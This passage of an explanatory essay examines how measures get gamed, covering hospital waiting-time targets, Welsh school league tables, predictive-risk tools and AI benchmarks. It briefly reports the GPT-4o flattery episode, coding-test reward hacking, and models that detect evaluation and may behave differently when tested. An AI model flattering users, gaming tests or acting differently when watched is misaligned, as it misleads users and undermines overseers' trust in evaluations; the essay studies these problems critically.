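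The GPT-4o episode supports this reading. According to OpenAI, another reward signal had been limiting flattery until the new signals weakened its influence. If so, reinforcement learning had been restraining the behaviour that Acemoglu blames it for, and the outcome depended on the balance between the signals. This offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI did not discover that it had upset the balance until after it released the model.

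The second part of the argument has much less support. In its favour, the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had expected to be subtle, affected conversations as different as a request for praise and a decision made in anger. But approval applies to every conversation, so this isn't a case of training on one task harming another. Hardt's evidence points the other way, since models that competed on one set of pictures also did better on others, though these were image classifiers rather than agents.

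Acemoglu also compares AI companies to social media companies, which harmed society by pursuing growth and a few narrow metrics. The comparison best fits models trained on user approval, because a flattering answer and an infuriating post can both get a response that the user would not endorse on reflection. It fits models trained on coding tests less well, because the user's mood doesn't affect whether a program passes. The danger there is that the tests check too little. To find out whether narrow training distorts a model in general, researchers would have to train one of two identical copies further on a single task's score, then compare how both behave on unrelated work.

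## Ways to reduce the distortion, and what they cost

A remedy has to fit the failure. A developer whose coding tests check too little can write more tests, but asking more users whether they liked GPT-4o's answers would not have exposed its flattery. Most remedies also mean giving up something else that people want from a measure.

| Failure | Remedies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Selection favours the measure's errors | Combining measures, early stopping | More testing, or some lost improvement |
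| People game the measure | Secrecy, randomisation, deciding part of it afterwards, rules that anticipate gaming | Less fairness and less clarity |
| The measure leaves something out | More measures, human discretion | Inconsistency and favouritism |
| The measure replaces the goal in people's minds | Using it to diagnose problems, without rewards | Weaker incentives |
| The target was wrong from the start | Debate about aims, validity tests | Time, and arguments people would rather avoid |

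Early stopping, manipulation-proof rules and validity tests all need information that designers often lack, such as how easily people can alter each feature. Any school or employer can try the other methods.

### Keeping the measure secret

People can't aim at a measure they don't know about. Manheim (2018) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that a secret measure can still motivate them if they understand the goal. Sales staff who know that their firm wants loyal customers, but not how their own work will be judged, may decide that the safest course is to treat customers well. If they don't understand the goal either, the rewards will seem arbitrary.

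People gradually work out a secret measure by seeing who gets rewarded, and managers may leak the details if their own careers depend on the results. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy works best for a measure that is used once, such as a new exam paper each year, although pupils who know the usual types of question still have an advantage.

In the Kenyan phone experiment, the ordinary rule was more accurate when people couldn't see the formula. But someone who can't see how an institution judged her can't point out its mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that many of the Dutch parents wrongly accused of welfare fraud were victims of incorrect data and had no way to challenge it.

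Exams are a model for a partial compromise. The questions are secret only until the exam, and afterwards pupils can see their marks and appeal. A lender could similarly show a rejected applicant the data it held about her and its main reasons, without publishing the whole formula. But each explanation would reveal a little of the formula, and applicants could share what they learned. Manheim thinks public authorities have a heavier duty to be fair than private firms do, which is a good reason for a welfare office to accept more gaming in return for openness.

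### Leaving part of the measure to chance or until later

Suppose inspectors judge a school on two subjects drawn at random from ten at the end of the year. Coaching pupils for one particular test then helps the school only one year in five. Manheim points out that this kind of uncertainty makes gaming less rewarding on average, even when everyone knows the possible measures.

Testing all ten subjects and averaging the results would discourage coaching about as much as drawing two at random, because each subject would count for a tenth of the result on average either way. The draw avoids the other eight tests, but an unlucky school that is strong in eight subjects may be judged on its two weak ones. A district could also use randomisation to find out whether a measure works, by assigning different measures to different schools by lot and comparing what happens.

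An evaluator can also wait to see what people do before choosing the final measure. A firm might announce four measures of sales performance and warn that a panel will drop any that staff appear to have gamed. A salesperson who pushes unwanted products on customers then risks getting no credit for them. Manheim would limit this method to part of the measure, such as the weights, because someone who designs the whole measure afterwards can justify almost any decision. Even with that limit, the method delays feedback, looks unfair and leaves room for favouritism. An independent panel helps prevent favouritism, as does announcing in advance that a lottery will set the weights at the end of the year.

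### When several measures are better than one

In the earlier example of a university entrance test, ability and luck varied equally. If the university averages four test scores instead of using one, and an applicant's luck on each test is independent, good and bad luck partly cancel out. But some applicants, no more or less able than the rest, might find a way to add 10 points to a score.

| What the university averages | Average ability of the top 1% |
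|---|---|
| One test, no cheating | 1.88 |
| Four tests, no cheating | 2.38 |
| Four tests, with a different 1% of applicants cheating on each | 1.42 |
| Four tests, with the same 1% cheating on all of them | About 0 |

Four times as many people cheat in the third row as in the last, but each raises their average score by only 2.5 points. Ignoring every applicant's best result would undo most of the damage. In the last row, one trick, such as paying a stand-in, works on every test. Cheats take nearly all the places, and the three extra tests don't help.

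Manheim makes the same point about schools. Testing more subjects doesn't help if pupils cheat, and it takes up lesson time. Recording the hours spent on art would protect art lessons better, even though hours are a crude measure, because a school that measures only reading and arithmetic gives everything else a weight of zero.

Combining groups' results into one average can also mislead. Suppose poorer pupils average 60 in one state and 55 in another, while richer pupils average 80 and 75. The first state does better with both groups. But if 80 per cent of its pupils are poor, compared with 20 per cent in the second, its overall average is 64 and the second state's is 71. Publishing the groups separately avoids this mistake, but it gives up the single ranking that people often wanted.

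### Asking less of a measure

A firm can pay a bonus for reaching a fixed sales figure instead of rewarding every extra sale. Manheim expects this to reduce the temptation to pester customers or steal colleagues' credit. But people may treat a limit as a target. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to get as close to the limit as possible, and Manheim thinks crews may have ended up more overworked than before.

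Another option is to use a measure only for diagnosis, for example to find struggling employees and pair them with successful ones. Keeping a measure in this role is hard. Britain introduced a phonics check that researchers found useful for identifying young children at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way of grading teachers and schools. Psychiatric diagnoses in the United States have a similar problem. An insurer may cover treatment for panic disorder but not for generalised anxiety, so a clinician whose patient can't otherwise afford care has a strong reason to adjust the diagnosis.

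Like Muller, Manheim accepts that it is sometimes best not to measure at all. Since 1999 the countries of the United Kingdom have run their own health services and schools, and their different choices provide some evidence about the effects of targets and published results.

### Hospital waiting times

From 2001 the English government set a maximum wait for planned hospital treatment, which fell in steps from 18 months to six months by the end of 2005. The government published each hospital's performance, and managers who missed the target could lose their jobs. Scotland had a 12-month limit for most of this period but no comparable penalties. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how the two countries changed between the late 1990s and 2004.

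| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait at the 90th percentile | 55 days shorter |
| Planned admissions | 11% higher |
| Emergency admissions and length of stay | No clear change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 percentage points lower |

Hospitals also gamed the target by suspending patients from the waiting list or removing them, so that their waiting time didn't count. When the share of patients about to breach the target rose by one percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, but it also removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more. Gaming and real improvement therefore happened together.

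Shorter waits for planned operations are unlikely to have saved heart-attack patients, so English hospitals were probably improving for other reasons too. The death rates are better evidence that the target did no serious harm than that it saved lives.

In a companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper and colleagues checked unpublished data as well as the published figures, which hospitals had more reason to make look good. The results of the comparison with Scotland depended on which data were used, but the proportion of long waits fell in both sets. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, compared England with Wales. After 2001, the two countries differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. According to Propper and colleagues, an earlier version of that work also found that targets cut waits.

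From 2004, a separate target required England's emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours. The government later relaxed this to 95 per cent. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) found a very large spike in departures at four hours, which looks like a classic case of meeting a target without serving its purpose. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, some apparently only to meet the deadline, and government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5 per cent.

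Yet the target shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and their death rate fell by 14 per cent at 30 days and 3 per cent at one year. To find out why deaths fell, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. The effect on deaths varied with how ill patients were, as did the time saved. It did not vary with how crowded the wards were, although crowding affected how many extra patients doctors admitted. Faster treatment, rather than the extra admissions, therefore seems to have saved lives.

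Because the target covered the whole country, Gruber and colleagues had no untreated group for comparison. They used the shape of the distribution of waits to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target, and assumed that the patients whom doctors hurried through were otherwise typical. Their checks supported this assumption, but only for characteristics that hospitals had recorded. Later research also suggests that delay itself is dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival.

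### League tables in Wales

One way to reduce the distortion is to stop publishing the measure, as the Welsh government did in July 2001 when it abolished its tables of secondary schools' exam results. England and Wales had both published such tables since 1992. The national curriculum, exams and school inspections stayed much the same. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, found that Welsh results then fell relative to English ones by 1.92 grades per pupil at GCSE, the exams that pupils take at 16. The proportion of pupils with at least five good passes, the figure newspapers used to rank schools, fell by 3.4 percentage points. They found no effect in schools in the top quarter of the tables.

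Results also fell on a measure that the tables hadn't included, so the difference wasn't only due to English schools pushing borderline pupils over the five-pass threshold. But both measures came from the same exams, so if Welsh teachers had used their freedom to teach things that GCSEs don't test, the study would have recorded only the loss. A test that no school had prepared for would have been a better check. Wales reversed the policy in 2011, and according to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*, publicity about the research contributed to that decision.

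These targets had unusual advantages. A long wait is bad in itself, so the measure was close to the goal, and GCSEs matter to pupils whether or not anyone ranks their school. The results are therefore much weaker evidence that paying police per arrest would work.

### Judgement without a measure

The alternative to a metric is often judgement that nobody records, although critics of metrics tend to compare a faulty number with good professional judgement. Before the four-hour target, England had no systematic data on emergency waits. A nurse quoted by Gruber and colleagues remembered people spending 12 hours on trolleys, and some still being there when staff returned the next morning.

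Without official figures, institutions can also choose what to reveal. Burgess and colleagues checked what 17 secondary schools in Cardiff told parents after the tables ended. Twelve still published their main exam result, and the five that didn't had significantly lower results than the local average.

Records also help outsiders find bias. Because the hospital had kept the health-care model's scores, Obermeyer's team could show that the model underrated Black patients. A manager who promotes people on instinct leaves much less to examine. Replacing numbers with ratings from colleagues does not guarantee fairness either. Manheim warns that people will curry favour with whoever rates them.

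This is a strong case for keeping records, but it doesn't show that jobs or pay should depend on them. The evidence on how much discretion to leave people is mixed. Manheim cites research by Imran Rasul and colleagues, including a study of the Nigerian civil service, which found that officials with more autonomy were more effective. But the four-hour target worked by restricting doctors' discretion, and when doctors reviewed the health-care model's choices, they corrected little of its bias. These results may differ because an emergency doctor sees each patient but not the harm that builds up in the queue, while an official running a varied project knows things that no target covers.

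England's waiting-time policy combined targets with discretion. The government set the targets and gave managers of successful hospitals more freedom in how they ran them. Discretion over exceptions was riskier. Hospitals could suspend patients from the waiting list if they were too ill for surgery or unable to attend. This was sensible, because the waiting time didn't account for such cases, but hospitals also used suspensions to game the target. An employer or hospital that allows exceptions therefore needs to record the reason for each and have someone else check the records for patterns.

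### Agreeing on aims and questioning a system

Better design cannot fix a measure when the people choosing it want different things. Manheim gives the example of education, whose aims include a satisfying life, a good job, curiosity and informed citizenship. He recommends structured discussion to find a compromise everyone can accept. This takes too much time for minor decisions. For major ones, he thinks a measure built on incompatible goals is often worse than none.

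Debate before a system is in use can also stop a bad one. The proposed American score for allocating kidneys predicted how many years of life each patient would gain from a transplant, but it would have put two patients in the wrong order about 32 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues report that the proposal was rejected partly because of this low accuracy. A developer who checked only whether the score beat chance might have considered it a success.

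Wang and colleagues also offer a rubric for challenging predictive systems. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a post about their work, explains that it has 27 questions based on their seven critiques. Campaigners can use it to oppose a system and developers can use it to find faults. For the COMPAS risk score, the critiques lead to questions such as these:

- **Would something other than detention solve the problem?** Some defendants miss court because they can't get time off work. One study found that simply reminding people of their court dates reduced missed appearances.
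- **Can defendants correct the data?** Mistakes in criminal records have led to wrong decisions, and defendants can't change what COMPAS uses.
- **Can people choose answers that improve their score?** The questionnaire asks whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal". A defendant hoping to go home can guess the safer reply, and the developer acknowledges that some people may fake their answers.

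Questions like these are useful only if someone independent checks the answers, because a company can easily reply with its own figures, which outside tests may not support. The health technology company Epic said its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an accuracy score of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study put the score at 0.63.

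### Inquiry instead of benchmark scores

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that benchmarks and safety tests inevitably become less reliable as developers and models adapt to them, so replacing each failed test with a harder one only delays the problem. Their proposal for governing AI through inquiry, published in August 2026 in the American policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls for an oversight body whose main job is to check whether the tests still work.

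An oversight body would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden jump to the top of a benchmark or gains that don't appear in real use. Every major evaluation would lapse unless someone showed that it was still valid. Overseers would keep separate measures of safety, fairness and reliability instead of adding them into one score. For a social media platform, they would ask who was being harmed, what would count as evidence of failure, and who had the right to raise the question, rather than asking whether engagement was up.

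Gasser and colleagues compare AI oversight to the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror that was the wrong shape by about two microns. The mirror had passed its tests because the testing instruments were faulty too. Hubble is a good example of trusting a bad measure, but a second, independent instrument would have revealed the fault, so the example supports better measurement at least as much as it supports inquiry.

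They also overstate how directly AI adapts when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on. A model normally changes only when developers train it on the results or on similar material, and developers can keep some tests out of training. Not every measure decays under pressure, either, since waiting times in England remained informative through years of threats to managers' jobs. Their argument that models can now detect when someone is evaluating them is stronger, because it means that even a secret test may not show how a model normally behaves. Monitoring models after release is therefore important, but a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that it was still underdeveloped.

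An inquiry could easily turn into another checklist. A company might answer the question about harm with the same paragraph every year, or renew an evaluation just by signing a form. Gasser and colleagues suggest independent reviews and several evaluators with different incentives, but leave the design of the institutions to later research. An essay from the Social Science Research Council argues that ethical AI should be a continuing, community-led practice of questioning rather than a checklist, but saying this won't prevent it from becoming one.

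An inquiry is more likely to stay useful if outsiders can add questions and obtain the data to answer them, and if the answers can delay or change a release. A company that gave vague replies would then risk such a delay or change. But the company would not know in advance everything it had to prove, which is unfair in the same way as letting an evaluator choose a measure afterwards. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing fixed thresholds for well-understood dangers and using inquiries to look for dangers the thresholds miss. In English hospitals, such an inquiry might have begun with the patients suspended from the waiting list, whose delays the official figures left out.
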